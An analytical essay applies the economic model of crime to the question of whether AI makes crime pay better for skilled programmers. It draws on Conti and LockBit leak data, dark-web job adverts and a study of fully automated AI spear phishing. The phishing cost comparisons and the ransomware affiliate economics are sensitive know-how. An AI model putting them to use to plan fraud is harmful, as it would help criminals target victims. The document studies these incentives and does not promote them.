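# How AI changes the relative payoff of crime and legitimate work for skilled people

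## The choice between crime and legitimate work

People who can program, find flaws in software or run online operations can earn money from legitimate jobs or from fraud, extortion and data theft. Economists treat this as a choice between occupations, each with its own earnings, costs and risks. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters to that choice because tools that speed up a programmer's paid work may also speed up a criminal's, and may lower what employers will pay programmers.

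Consider a hypothetical system administrator in a country where such jobs are scarce. She estimates that she has an 80% chance of having work, which would pay $30,000 a year. An acquaintance offers her a share in an online extortion scheme that would bring in more than that. Whether she would be better off joining depends on how much she would keep after paying for tools and partners, how likely the police are to catch her, how much a conviction would harm her and how much she would hate doing it. The economic model of crime combines these factors into a single comparison between crime and legitimate work.

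### From Becker's formula to a yearly test

The model dates from 1968, when the American economist Gary Becker published an article that he reprinted six years later. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. (Utility is the economist's measure of how much a person values an outcome; expected utility weights each outcome by its probability.) Some people become criminals, on this view, "not because their basic motivation differs from that of other persons" but because their costs and benefits differ. For a single offence he wrote:

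EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, including the money value of any thrill or shame, p is the probability of conviction, f is the money equivalent of the punishment and U is the person's utility function. The offender ends up with Y − f if convicted and Y otherwise. Expressing punishment in money allows fines and prison to be compared on one scale. The money equivalent of a prison term is the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value they place on the lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence is a larger punishment for someone who could earn more outside.

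Becker took the legal alternative more or less as given. Ehrlich (1973), in *Participation in Illegitimate Activities*, built a fuller model in which people divide their time between legal and illegal work, and legal work carries the risk of losing the job. Ehrlich (1975), in *On the Relation between Education and Crime*, restated this model and pointed out that many offenders, especially those who dislike risk, do best to keep some legal work as partial insurance. For them the relevant comparison is between the next hour of crime and the next hour of legal work. The administrator, for example, might well keep her job and commit crimes in the evenings. Ehrlich also counted the damage that a criminal record does to later job prospects, which gives a simple reason why people reoffend.

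Both models shrink to plain arithmetic for a person who is risk-neutral, meaning that she values a gamble at its average payout. Setting U(x) = x, Becker's formula becomes p(Y − f) + (1 − p)Y, which is Y − p·f. Counting by the year instead of by the offence, and splitting Y into its parts, crime is the better choice when

g − k − p·s − m > w

The terms are as follows.

- g, gross criminal income, is what the offender expects to receive in a year before costs.
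- k, the cost of offending, covers tools, access, laundering fees and partners' shares. What remains, g − k, is take-home pay from crime, and it is far smaller than the losses victims suffer.
- p, certainty, is the yearly chance that the authorities identify, catch and punish the offender.
- s, severity, is the money equivalent of the punishment, including time in prison and a lost career.
- m, moral cost, is what someone would have to pay this person to overcome her reluctance. For people who enjoy offending it is negative.
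- w, expected legal earnings, is the chance of having legal work multiplied by what it pays.

The relative payoff of crime is the left side of the yearly test minus the right. Ehrlich (1996), in *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses*, used almost the same expression. He subtracted direct costs, the forgone legal wage and the expected penalty from the payoff, and asked whether the remainder exceeded a threshold reflecting the person's distaste for crime. The yearly test moves the wage to the right side and the distaste to the left.

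Suppose the administrator's take-home pay from crime would be $40,000, her yearly chance of punishment 1%, the punishment equivalent to losing $300,000, and her moral cost $15,000. Her expected legal earnings are 80% of $30,000, or $24,000. Expected punishment is 1% of $300,000, or $3,000, so crime is worth 40,000 − 3,000 − 15,000 = $22,000 to her. Legal work is worth $2,000 more, so she chooses it.

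| Change | Value of crime | Legal earnings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $22,000 | $24,000 | Legal work |
| Criminal take-home pay rises 10% | $26,000 | $24,000 | Crime |
| Expected legal earnings fall 10% | $22,000 | $21,600 | Crime |
| Certainty or severity doubles | $19,000 | $24,000 | Legal work |

The larger a term is in dollars, the more a given percentage change in it matters. One per cent of her criminal take-home pay is $400, one per cent of her legal earnings is $240, and one per cent of her expected punishment is $30. So a modest change in either kind of pay can outweigh a large proportional change in enforcement, at least when p is as low as 1%. To undo the 10% rise in criminal pay, the authorities would have to raise expected punishment from $3,000 to $5,000, which means raising p from 1% to about 1.7%.

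The example deliberately places her close to her threshold. A colleague with the same prospects and a moral cost of $60,000 would need criminal take-home pay of $87,000, more than double the offer, to be indifferent between the two options. Ehrlich concluded that because thresholds vary, total crime responds to a change in pay or punishment even if nobody already committed to crime responds, since the change moves some people at the margin across their own threshold. The model is a theory about those people, and it predicts no change for most of the population.

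### Why certainty and severity are not interchangeable

In the table, doubling the probability of punishment (p) has the same effect as doubling its severity (s). But judges and criminologists have long believed that certainty of punishment deters more than severity does, and Becker worked out what that belief implies.

Go back to the formula with a general utility function and raise each variable by 1%. A 1% rise in p shifts a little probability from the good outcome to the bad one, and costs the offender 0.01·p·[U(Y) − U(Y − f)]. A 1% rise in f makes the bad outcome worse, and costs about 0.01·p·f·U′(Y − f), where U′ is marginal utility, the value of one more dollar. Dividing both by 0.01·p·f, certainty deters more when

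[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

The left side is the average value of a dollar over the range between Y − f and Y, and the right side is the value of a dollar at the bottom of that range. The left side is larger only if each extra dollar is worth more the richer a person gets, which is what a preference for risk means. For risk-averse people, each extra dollar is worth less, so severity deters more. For risk-neutral people, the two sides are equal.

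Suppose a crime brings in $100,000 and carries a 10% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $64,000. For a risk-averse person whose utility is the square root of income in thousands of dollars, the expected utility of the crime is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Raising the probability of punishment by a tenth, to 11%, lowers expected utility to 9.56. Raising the punishment by a tenth instead, to $70,400, lowers it to about 9.544, so the harsher punishment deters slightly more.

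If the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity, as most statistical studies suggest, the original formula implies that offenders on balance like risk. That conclusion depends on how the formula treats income. In his survey of the field, *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, Eide (1997) explains that Brown and Reynolds (1973) rewrote the formula to start from the person's income before the crime. A successful offender then has that income plus the gain, and a convicted one has that income minus the punishment. Because a convicted offender now loses the gain as well as bearing the penalty, a 1% rise in certainty deters a risk-neutral person more than a 1% rise in severity. This result depends on convicted offenders losing the proceeds of the crime.

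Police and courts are expensive, while longer sentences appear to cost little, so a government facing risk-neutral offenders could save money by catching fewer people and punishing them more harshly. Becker recognized this advantage but noted that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is very heavy.

### Objections, and how economists answer them

Few people calculate this payoff. Becker argued that his theory doesn't require them to, because it assumes neither complete information nor rapid calculation, and p is whatever the person believes the chance of punishment to be. The model can therefore still describe people's choices, but it implies that enforcement deters potential offenders only as far as they notice it. If the administrator believes her chance of punishment is 5% when it is really 1%, crime is worth only $10,000 to her, and her mistaken belief deters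 her more than the actual risk would.

Eide did not think the reply fully answered the objection that people have limited powers of reasoning and settle for a choice that is good enough. Laboratory subjects also violate the axioms of expected utility, including in an experiment where some of the gambles were burglaries. But he found that the model's predictions kept the same direction when he replaced expected utility with a theory in which people weight probabilities unevenly. The misjudgements seem to distort the size of the predicted effects more than their direction.

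The gains from crime usually come at once, while the punishment comes later and is spread over years, so an impatient person will give little weight to the last years of a long sentence. Impatience may therefore be another reason that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. In *The Socially Bounded Decision Making of Persistent Property Offenders*, Shover and Honaker (1992) studied persistent thieves whose way of life led them to discount or ignore the risk of legal punishment. Someone in the administrator's position who ignored that risk would value crime at $25,000 and accept the offer. But salaried technicians with careers to lose may well look further ahead than these thieves did.

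The same weakness can also bias the result in the opposite direction. *Dynamic Models of Criminal Careers*, a chapter from the US National Academies, criticizes the standard models as static because they leave out how future opportunities affect decisions today. A junior programmer whose pay is low now but likely to rise quickly has far more to lose than this year's salary. The yearly test captures some of that loss through s, which includes the lost career, but only if the programmer is punished.

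Crime is also part of some people's identity. *The Economics of Hacking* (Hui and Zhou, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than 200 hackers in which 36% said they hacked to improve their technical abilities, 34% to solve puzzles and only 4% mainly to make money. Self-reports that old are weak evidence about organised extortion, but they do show that m can be negative. Ehrlich answered this kind of objection by arguing that people with unusual motives may still respond to incentives like everybody else. That is reasonable, but an analyst who may adjust m after the fact can explain any behaviour. Becker avoided this problem by holding preferences fixed and predicting only the effect of changes in the other terms. Used that way, the test can predict which way a fall in legal pay will push two similar colleagues, but it cannot explain why only one of them turns to crime.

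A more technical objection is that not everything can be converted into a fixed dollar amount. In *The Supply of Legal and Illegal Activity*, Heineke and Block (1973) model a person who cares separately about hours of legal work, hours of crime and wealth. Some people have what they call "absolute honesty", meaning that no sum of money would make them offend, so no finite m exists for them. For others, m exists but may change with their wealth and with how much crime they already commit. A single fixed m is therefore a special case. Without it, higher legal pay, higher criminal pay or harsher penalties could each increase or reduce hours of crime. For example, an offender whose criminal pay rises may spend fewer hours on crime, just as a well-paid consultant may work fewer days.

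Ehrlich conceded the ambiguity for people who already offend but argued that it matters little for total crime. Someone deciding whether to start has no criminal income, so higher criminal pay makes her richer only if she starts. Her choice therefore depends only on how crime compares with legitimate work. This seems right, and it helps explain which skilled people turn to crime, though it is less helpful for explaining how hard existing offenders work.

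The criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke proposed a looser model than the economists'. In *The Reasoning Criminal*, they assumed that offenders make decisions to benefit themselves, but that limited time, ability and information constrain their rationality. Clarke and Cornish (1985), in *Modeling Offenders' Decisions*, also wanted separate models for separate crimes, and distinguished the decision to become involved in crime from the decision to commit a particular offence. Steele (2015), in *How Offenders Make Decisions*, interviewed 46 offenders and found that the degree of rationality varied between people and between types of offence. The yearly test models the decision to become involved, which people usually have time to think about, and would be a poor model of offences such as a fight outside a bar.

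### The argument that AI tips skilled people towards crime

Put in the terms of the inequality, the argument has five premises.

1. AI raises an offender's output, so that the same hours bring in more money or cost less to carry out.
2. Offenders keep the gain. It does not drain away to rivals, suppliers or better-defended victims.
3. AI lowers the expected legal earnings of the same people.
4. People respond to the difference between the two.
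5. Expected punishment, p·s, does not rise enough to offset it.

The argument does not need all of these claims. For the administrator, either a 10% rise in criminal take-home pay or a 10% fall in legal earnings is enough. So even if AI left criminal pay unchanged, a bad enough job market for programmers could still support the conclusion. But the conclusion needs the claims about both response and punishment, whichever kind of pay changes.

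The word "same" in the third premise matters more than it seems to. AI complements a skill when it makes people who have it more valuable, and substitutes for the skill when it does their work. If a company no longer needs a junior programmer because software writes the code, a criminal gang may not need one either. The argument works best for people whose skills AI replaces in the legal market and complements in the criminal one. Such people may exist, for instance where employers hire for routine work but crime rewards initiative, but the argument needs evidence that they do.

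### The argument that it does not

The opposing argument is that AI also raises the payoff of legitimate work. A programmer who can do twice as much for a criminal can also do more for an employer or for herself. Ehrlich's work on schooling offers a comparison. He considered training so general that it raised legal wages, illegal wages and the cost of punishment in the same proportion, without changing the chance of capture, the risk of unemployment or the relative preference for crime. Such training need not change how people divide their time between legal and illegal work. Training that raised only legal wages would draw people away from crime. If AI resembles either kind of training, higher criminal output is no reason for alarm.

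Ehrlich's conditions are strict, however, as the administrator's case shows. If her legal and criminal pay both rise by 10%, crime is worth $26,000 to her and legal work $26,400, so she stays in legal work. If both rise by 20%, crime is worth $30,000 and legal work $28,800, so she switches. Equal percentage raises add more dollars to her criminal pay because it is larger, while her moral cost and expected punishment stay the same. If those two grew in proportion to her earnings, she would never switch. The punishment probably does become more severe as her earnings rise, since she would lose a better career. Heineke and Block argued that their predecessors had assumed away the question of whether moral cost grows with income.

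Defenders can use AI tools too. In Ehrlich's market model, potential victims spend more on protection as crime increases, which raises offenders' costs and reduces what they can take. Hui and Zhou add that hackers who can find a flaw can report it as well as exploit it. Software owners can pay for such reports through legal rewards called bug bounties. Hui and Zhou also cite a study of a large hacking forum in which a 1% increase in discussion of one kind of attack was associated with a fall of between 0.03% and 0.12% in attacks of that kind, apparently because defenders also learn from the discussion. The effect is small and predates the current generation of AI, but it is evidence against the assumption that wider access to attack skills must favour attackers.

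Competition can also reduce the payoff of crime. Good targets are limited, and Ehrlich noted that as the number of offenders grows, later ones are left with less profitable targets. If AI lets many more people attempt the same frauds on the same victims, earnings per offender fall, an effect known as saturation. Some of the newcomers will be people who previously lacked the skill, which hurts those who sold it. New offenders keep arriving until the next one would do no better than in legal work, after allowing for risk and reluctance to commit crime, and by then most of the extra profit has gone.

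Competition can remove the profit from AI-assisted crime, and with it a skilled person's reason to take it up, while the number of victims keeps rising. In Hui and Zhou's analysis of cheap mass attacks, when the cost of each additional attack falls, there are more attacks and each brings a smaller return.

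## What skilled offenders take home

How much profit competition can remove from crime depends on how much offenders keep in the first place. Published figures on cybercrime run from hundreds of billions of dollars a year down to wages of about $1,500 a month, because they measure different things. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- Victims' losses are everything a crime costs its targets, including repairs.
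- A gang's revenue is the money that reaches the criminals.
- A member's pay is the part of that revenue that goes to one person.
- Pay after costs and risk is the left side of the yearly test, with that person's pay as g. Only this quantity is comparable with a legal salary.

In a hypothetical extortion attack, a company spends $600,000 restoring its systems, loses $400,000 in sales and pays a $200,000 ransom, for a total loss of $1.2 million. The person who carried out the attack receives 80% of the ransom, or $160,000. He pays $10,000 for the access he bought and splits the rest with two partners, leaving each with $50,000, or about $45,000 after a 10% laundering fee. That is less than 4% of what the victim lost, before accounting for the chance of prison.

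### Why damage totals say little about earnings

*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a paper from the AI policy institute GovAI, reviews 27 earlier estimates, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. It estimates the damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total consists of roughly $200 billion that individuals lose directly, $200 billion that businesses lose or spend responding to attacks, and $100 billion of additional spending on defence.

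Offenders receive none of the defence spending, nor the part of the business figure that goes to lawyers and repair firms. The rest is stolen or extorted money, but nobody has a reliable count of the people who share it, so their average earnings are uncertain. A total of $200 billion would average $200,000 each among a million people, but only $10,000 among 20 million, a count that would include call-centre staff and people who lend their bank accounts.

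Victims' losses and offenders' earnings can also change independently. A hospital that refuses to pay a ransom and spends weeks rebuilding its records suffers a large loss, but its attackers earn nothing. So even a correct forecast that AI will raise cybercrime damage by a fifth does not imply that a skilled person could earn a fifth more from crime.

### The Conti payroll

The most detailed record of pay inside a criminal group comes from Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that its users can demand payment for the key. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian security researcher published the gang's internal chats. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analysed 168,624 of the messages, which 463 users had exchanged since June 2020.

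The messages contained Bitcoin addresses, and the researchers could trace the payments because Bitcoin transactions are public. They read the conversation around each address and labelled the address as salary, reimbursement, ransom or something else. They then looked for ransoms that the chats did not mention. Conti's affiliates carried out attacks with the gang's software and kept a share of the ransom, and many known ransom payments had split immediately into two wallets in an exact proportion. The researchers searched for other payments that split this way, came almost entirely from the kinds of source that victims used, and later reached addresses in the leak. They found 75 likely ransom addresses, some belonging to Conti and some to its predecessor, Ryuk.

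Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million of income to Conti, including ransoms already known, and $31.2 million of expenses. At least $21.9 million of the expenses went to salaries, and another $5.4 million went to addresses that received both salaries and reimbursements.

Much of the traced income never belonged to the core group, so the $46.7 million difference is not its profit. The gang's most common share was 20%, and the affiliate got the other 80%. If affiliates had taken 80% of all the traced income, the core group would have kept about $15.6 million, half of what it spent. Either its own staff carried out many of the attacks, or the tracing missed a great deal of income, or both. The tracing certainly missed a great deal, because the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis attributed $180 million to Conti in 2021 alone. A fifth of that, $36 million, would have covered the recorded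 expenses.

The pay of ordinary members is clearer. A manager known as mango sent the gang's leader a budget for the staff mango oversaw, which Gray and colleagues interpret as monthly salaries. Dividing each team's budget by its headcount gives the team's average pay.

| Team | People | Monthly budget | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
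| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| All | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

The average of $1,806 a month is about $21,700 a year. The new team's average is a little misleading because one of its three members had not started work. More surprisingly, the reverse engineers, who work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, earned less than the main team, even though their skill is one of the scarcer ones in the trade. Their team may have included trainees, but the budget lists only totals.

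Two adverts for legal jobs from the same years offered developers 125,000 roubles a month in Samara and 115,000 in Penza, both provincial Russian cities, plus a 10% annual bonus. The employer was a large Russian bank. *Come to the dark side*, a study on Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, reproduces the text of the adverts. At the study's rate of 75 roubles to the dollar, the jobs paid about $1,830 and $1,690 a month including the bonus, or about $1,600 and $1,470 after Russia's 13% income tax. Someone in Conti's main team therefore took home perhaps 17% to 28% more than these developers, assuming the criminal salary was untaxed. Two adverts are thin evidence, and a good programmer in Moscow could probably have earned more than either.

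That premium is small compensation for a risk of prison. If the administrator from the previous section had taken an average Conti job at $21,700 a year, it would have been worth $3,700 to her after subtracting $3,000 for expected punishment and $15,000 for moral cost, compared with $24,000 from legal work.

But some of Conti's staff did not know who they were working for. The gang recruited on ordinary Russian job sites, and its managers gave vague answers to employees who asked why their salaries came in cryptocurrency. For someone who believes the job is legal, m and the expected punishment are both zero, however high the real risk. They compare $1,874 with $1,600 and take the better offer. The payroll is therefore a poor guide to what gangs must pay people who understand the risk.

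The top earners received far more. From addresses that members appeared to claim as their own, Gray and colleagues traced about $1.2 million to tramp, whom the US government later described as a manager of operations, $470,000 to mango and $400,000 to baget. The fourth and fifth highest earners they could identify had $280,000 and $98,000. Tramp's total averages $60,000 a month over the 20 months of chats, about 33 times average pay in mango's teams. Baget's total is more relevant to skilled workers, because the US and British governments identified baget as a developer. It suggests that at least one technician earned many times the standard salary. These totals are rough, because a manager who handled other people's wages may have passed some of the money on, and members probably had addresses that never appeared in the chats.

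An affiliate earns a share of each ransom. At the usual split, a $500,000 ransom brings him $400,000, more than 18 years of the average salary. But if his victims refuse to pay, he earns nothing and must still cover what he spent on tools and access to their networks. A salaried employee bears neither that risk nor those costs, since Conti reimbursed staff for tools, so his k is close to zero and his g is small but fairly steady.

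### What job adverts offer

Job adverts cover a much wider range of employers than Conti, which is a single gang. Many of them appear on dark web forums, where users can trade anonymously. For its first study, Securelist collected about 200,000 employment posts published on 155 such forums between January 2020 and June 2022. It selected 867 about long-term or full-time IT work, of which just over 160 stated a salary. Kaspersky repeated the exercise with 2,225 posts from January 2023 to June 2025 in *Au cœur du marché de l'emploi du Dark Web* (2025).

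| Role | 2020–22, median per month | 2023–25, average |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineer | $4,000 | $5,000 per month |
| Penetration tester or attacker | $2,500 | $4,000 per month |
| Developer | $2,000 | $2,000 per month |
| Analyst | $1,750 | $10–$100 per task |
| Designer | $1,300 | $5–$500 per task |

Penetration testers break into computer systems, in the legal market at the owner's invitation. The apparent rise in their pay in the criminal market, from $2,500 to $4,000, is hard to interpret because one figure is a median and the other an average, and a few high offers raise an average more than a median. The later figures are also labelled "desired salary" and draw on both vacancies and job seekers' own posts, so they partly reflect what people hoped to earn. Kaspersky's researchers removed posts whose pay they thought inflated, since some forums require a minimum salary in every advert.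 They also converted euros at $1.50, far above the market rate, though three-quarters of the job seekers who named a salary did so in dollars.

These adverts offered reverse engineers two and a half times a developer's pay, while Conti's reverse engineers earned less than its main team. One likely reason is that forum adverts attract experienced specialists for short assignments, while gangs hire cheaper beginners as permanent staff. Offers also varied widely within a single occupation, with developers' pay in the first study ranging from $200 to $20,000 a month.

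Outside technical work, pay is often a commission. Kaspersky's *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025) puts the typical share of a team's income at 20% for money launderers, 30% for carders (who exploit stolen payment cards) and 50% for traffers (who steer victims to fraudulent sites). For a fraud's organiser, these shares are part of k. An organiser who needed a launderer and a traffer on those terms would have 30% of the income left for himself and everyone else.

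Workers may earn less than the advertised salary, because the employer is anonymous and they have no enforceable contract. Securelist warns that workers may go unpaid or be defrauded, and it found vacancies that offered only a future share of profits. If a penetration tester accepts $4,000 a month and there is a one in four chance each month that the employer disappears without paying, his expected pay is $3,000 a month. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so any such discount is a guess. Bonuses can raise pay above the advertised salary, since some employers also offer testers a percentage of what their break-ins bring in.

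Securelist found no significant difference between median IT pay in the criminal and legal markets, but the comparison depends on the country. At $2,000 a month, a developer would earn slightly more than the bank's developers in Samara and Penza, but the same offer would compare poorly with legal pay in rich countries. A 2016 Ponemon Institute survey, described in Dark Reading's *Cybercrime Doesn't Pay As Much As You'd Think*, put the average criminal hacker's income at about $30,000 a year, roughly a quarter of the $120,000 or so that a legitimate security professional earned. Most of the 300 or so respondents lived in the United States, Britain and Germany, and a critic at the security company Trend Micro objected that the sample seemed to leave out hackers in Russia, Brazil and China. Even so, the developer in Kaspersky's figures would earn a fifth of that decade-old legal salary, and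 the reverse engineer half.

So salaried criminal work can compete with legal work only where legal pay is low or legal jobs are hard to get. An employed engineer in Munich would have to own part of a criminal business, or work for a share of the ransom, for crime to pay better than her job.

### What LockBit's affiliates earned

In May 2025 someone hacked LockBit, another ransomware gang, and published the database behind the control panel that its affiliates used. The records run from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025, after a police operation had weakened the gang. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) found 75 accounts, of which the administrators had tagged 62 as "newbie" and only five as verified. Newcomers could join for $777. The database held 208 negotiation chats with victims, and in many of them the victim never replied.

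Only 19 of the addresses that LockBit set aside for its commission ever received money. Gen Digital, a security company, counted 40 active affiliates and put total ransoms at 24.8 bitcoin, worth about $2.66 million in June 2025. The affiliates received 80% of this, an average of about $53,000 each for just over four months, which would be excellent pay almost anywhere.

The average is misleading because there were only 19 payments, so at least 21 of the 40 active affiliates earned nothing through the panel. Castaño and colleagues report that the 19 commission addresses received 4.96 bitcoin in all, but the 16 they could match to ransoms in the chats received only 0.67 between them. The other three must have received 4.29, or about 87%. If LockBit charged its usual 20% on those too, the three ransoms averaged about $770,000 each at Gen Digital's valuation, and the other 16 averaged about $22,000.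 An affiliate's share of one of the smaller ransoms would be about $18,000 before costs. Without the three large payments, average income for the 40 active affiliates falls from $53,000 to about $7,000, which is roughly $20,000 a year when annualized. That is close to a Conti salary, but with much more risk of earning nothing.

TRM Labs' *LockBit Leak Provides Insight into Ransomware-as-a-Service (RaaS) Enterprise* estimates that an affiliate called Christopher, who sent more messages than anyone else in the leak, earned $196,240. If that is right, he earned more in four months than the average Conti employee would have earned in nine years. He was also unusually methodical in negotiation, so his income may reflect rare talent more than what affiliates typically earn.

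The panel probably understates what some affiliates earned. Dataconomy's *LockBit 4.0 panel breach shows internal disorder* (2025) suggests that some settled with victims outside the panel to avoid the 20% commission. Affiliates expecting a large ransom had the strongest reason to do this, so the missing payments may be the biggest.

Gang leaders also exaggerate. LockBit claimed on a criminal forum to earn $100,000 a month from sign-up fees. According to ITPro's *LockBit data dump reveals a treasure trove of intel*, the leaked records point to between $10,000 and $11,000 over the whole period, against about $456,000 from commissions. The false claim was useful advertising because it made the scheme look popular to potential recruits. People who rely on such boasts will overestimate g, and some will pay the $777 sign-up fee and earn nothing.

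### Small businesses and large fortunes

Programmers can also make money by selling criminal services. A "stresser" service rents out attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Musotto and Wall (2022), in *More Amazon than Mafia*, studied the records of one such service, which they call StressSquadZ, from its opening until police closed it six months later. Its prices ran from $1.99 for a trial to $249.99 for lifetime access. Customers made 359 payments totaling $4,067. The article also gives that sum as the monthly profit at the service's peak, which seems inconsistent with its list of payments. Two larger rivals made about $6,000 and $24,700 a month.

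Whichever reading is right, the owner did badly. Musotto and Wall write in *Nothing like the mafia*, a summary for general readers, that the service lost money for most of its life. It had many competitors, and police closed it just as it was beginning to attract customers. Yet a British teenager who created a similar tool at 15 allegedly made almost $400,000 from it. Timing and reputation probably explain the difference as much as programming skill does.

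Online drug markets, where sellers reach customers through anonymous websites, provide the best evidence of how uneven criminal income is. Sellers have to run an online business, though the trade is not a technical one, and the markets leave better records than most forms of crime. *Cryptomarkets and the Returns to Criminal Experience* (Ouellet, Décary-Hétu and Bergeron, 2022) surveyed sellers in late 2017. The 35 who reported their income for the previous year had a median of $10,000 and a mean of $83,404. One seller reported $1.28 million, about 44% of the group's total. The median hourly rate was $15, and the median time worked was 20 hours a week.

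Transaction data, which do not depend on sellers' honesty, show similar gaps. Ouellet and colleagues cite an analysis of these markets that put the median seller's revenue at $7,296 a year and the highest at nearly $1.5 million. They also cite 1992 interviews with 186 people on probation, which show that criminal income was skewed long before it moved online. A typical small drug seller netted $25 a month and a typical large one $2,500. The two online figures are probably closer to sales than to profit, because the survey's data table labels its variable as the value of drugs sold. Take-home pay would be lower, since sellers have to buy their stock.

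Skew makes the yearly test less reliable, because g is an average that includes the small chance of a fortune. Suppose crime offers the administrator a 10% chance of $400,000 and otherwise nothing. The average is $40,000, the same as her original offer, so a risk-neutral person would value the two equally. But suppose she is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of income in thousands of dollars. If crime is her only income, the gamble's expected utility is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so it is worth the same to her as a certain $4,000, a tenth of the average.

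If she can keep a job that pays a certain $24,000 and gamble in the evenings, her expected utility becomes 0.1 × √424 + 0.9 × √24, or about 6.47, the same as that of a certain income of $41,800. The gamble is now worth $17,800 to her before she allows for punishment and moral qualms. Ehrlich's point that legal work serves as insurance therefore implies that a skilled person with a secure salary can reasonably take a gamble that will probably fail, even if it would be foolish without that salary.

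### Whose earnings are missing

The sources miss different people, and not all of the errors are in the same direction. Leaks come from gangs large enough to keep payrolls and control panels, so they leave out the many small groups that never earned enough to need them. This makes crime look more profitable than it is. Surveys of active sellers have a similar bias because they leave out people who lost money and quit. In the drug survey, the researchers invited 1,091 seller accounts, received complete or partial answers from 133 people and could use the answers from 51.

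On the other hand, the most successful offenders have the most reason to hide. They can use several wallets, switch to currencies that are harder to trace than Bitcoin, and recruit people they know instead of advertising. Some of LockBit's affiliates offered victims a discount of about 20% for paying in Monero, a currency designed for privacy. Services that the police close early, like StressSquadZ, may also have been less careful than those that survived. Since a few large incomes make up so much of the total, missing even one can badly distort the average but barely change the median.

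For someone deciding whether to start, the earnings of typical newcomers are a better guide than the average or the top earners' income. Most of LockBit's accounts belonged to newcomers, and most accounts earned nothing through its panel. But first-year earnings are a poor measure of earnings over a career. Ouellet and colleagues found that online sellers who had begun by dealing drugs in person earned a median of $18 an hour and a mean of $79, compared with $13 and $20 for those who started online. The sample is small, and people with better suppliers may have earned more from the beginning. If experience is the cause, though, an offender who accepts poor pay at first may be investing in later income, as a trainee in a lawful profession does.

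## What AI adds to an offender's output

Most people in the leaked criminal records earned little. AI could change that by letting one person make more attempts, succeed more often, get more from each victim or work without partners. The first premise of the argument that AI tips skilled people towards crime is true only if at least one of these effects is large.

AI's most important effect could be to let an offender work without partners. The attacker in the earlier example kept about $45,000 of a ransom after sharing it with two partners. If AI could do the partners' work, he would keep $135,000. AI would then complement his skill and substitute for theirs. But if AI could do his work too, the gang that supplied the software could run the attack without him. Whether a skilled person gains therefore depends on which tasks AI takes over, not just on how much more one person can do.

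In The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026), Ari Redbord of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs argues that one person with an AI subscription can now do what used to take a team. TRM sells tools for tracing crypto crime, so it has some interest in the claim, but it rates AI use as mature only in scams and still emerging in hacking and ransomware.

### Attacks on everyone and attacks on a few

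Offenders have traditionally had to choose between reaching many people cheaply and working hard on a few. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. Mass spam is scalable, but an attack that takes work on each target is not, because its cost rises in proportion to the number of targets.

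In either case, the average gain per attempt has to exceed the average cost, counting all the attempts that fail. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This may get an attacker into an occasional account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. The need to profit on average helps explain why most people who neglect their security come to no harm.

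An attacker who spends hours on each victim also needs rich victims. Wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, according to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, so a targeted attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone else. Mass attackers reach millions of people, but their messages are easy to notice, which alerts defenders and attracts competitors.

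Herley classed spear phishing as an attack that does not scale. Phishing uses fraudulent messages to get people to click a link or give up information. Spear phishing tailors the message to its target, so somebody has to research each person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that researching one person and writing the message by hand took about 34 minutes. An automated system built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, did both for about four cents.

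Suppose one attempt in 80 brings in money, which is close to the middle estimate in the study. Each attempt by hand costs an offender about $3.11, made up of a cent for sending the message and time he could have spent earning the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. A successful attempt has to bring in about $250 to cover all 80. With AI, each attempt costs him about 14 cents, made up of five cents in fees and a minute of his time, so about $11 is enough.

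| What the offender could earn per hour elsewhere | Smallest worthwhile victim, by hand | Smallest worthwhile victim, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| $5.47 (Russian average) | $250 | $11 |
| $34.55 (US average) | $1,570 | $50 |

Heiding and colleagues used an industry estimate of $136 for the typical proceeds of a successful phishing attack. For both offenders in the table, phishing for that amount is worth the time only with AI.

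Cheaper attempts also make it less important to choose victims well. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover his costs. To reach that rate, he must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else. That is a demanding standard, since a positive mammogram is only about 14 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it. If AI cut the cost of an attempt by 99%, one success in 2,000 attempts would cover his costs, and a sign five times more common among profitable targets would be enough.

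### What the phishing experiments measured

The calculation assumes that people fall for AI's messages as readily as for a skilled person's. Heiding and colleagues tested this on 101 people recruited around universities and told to expect marketing emails. They randomly assigned them to four groups and counted how many clicked on a link. An ordinary scam email got 12% to click, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person checked and corrected.

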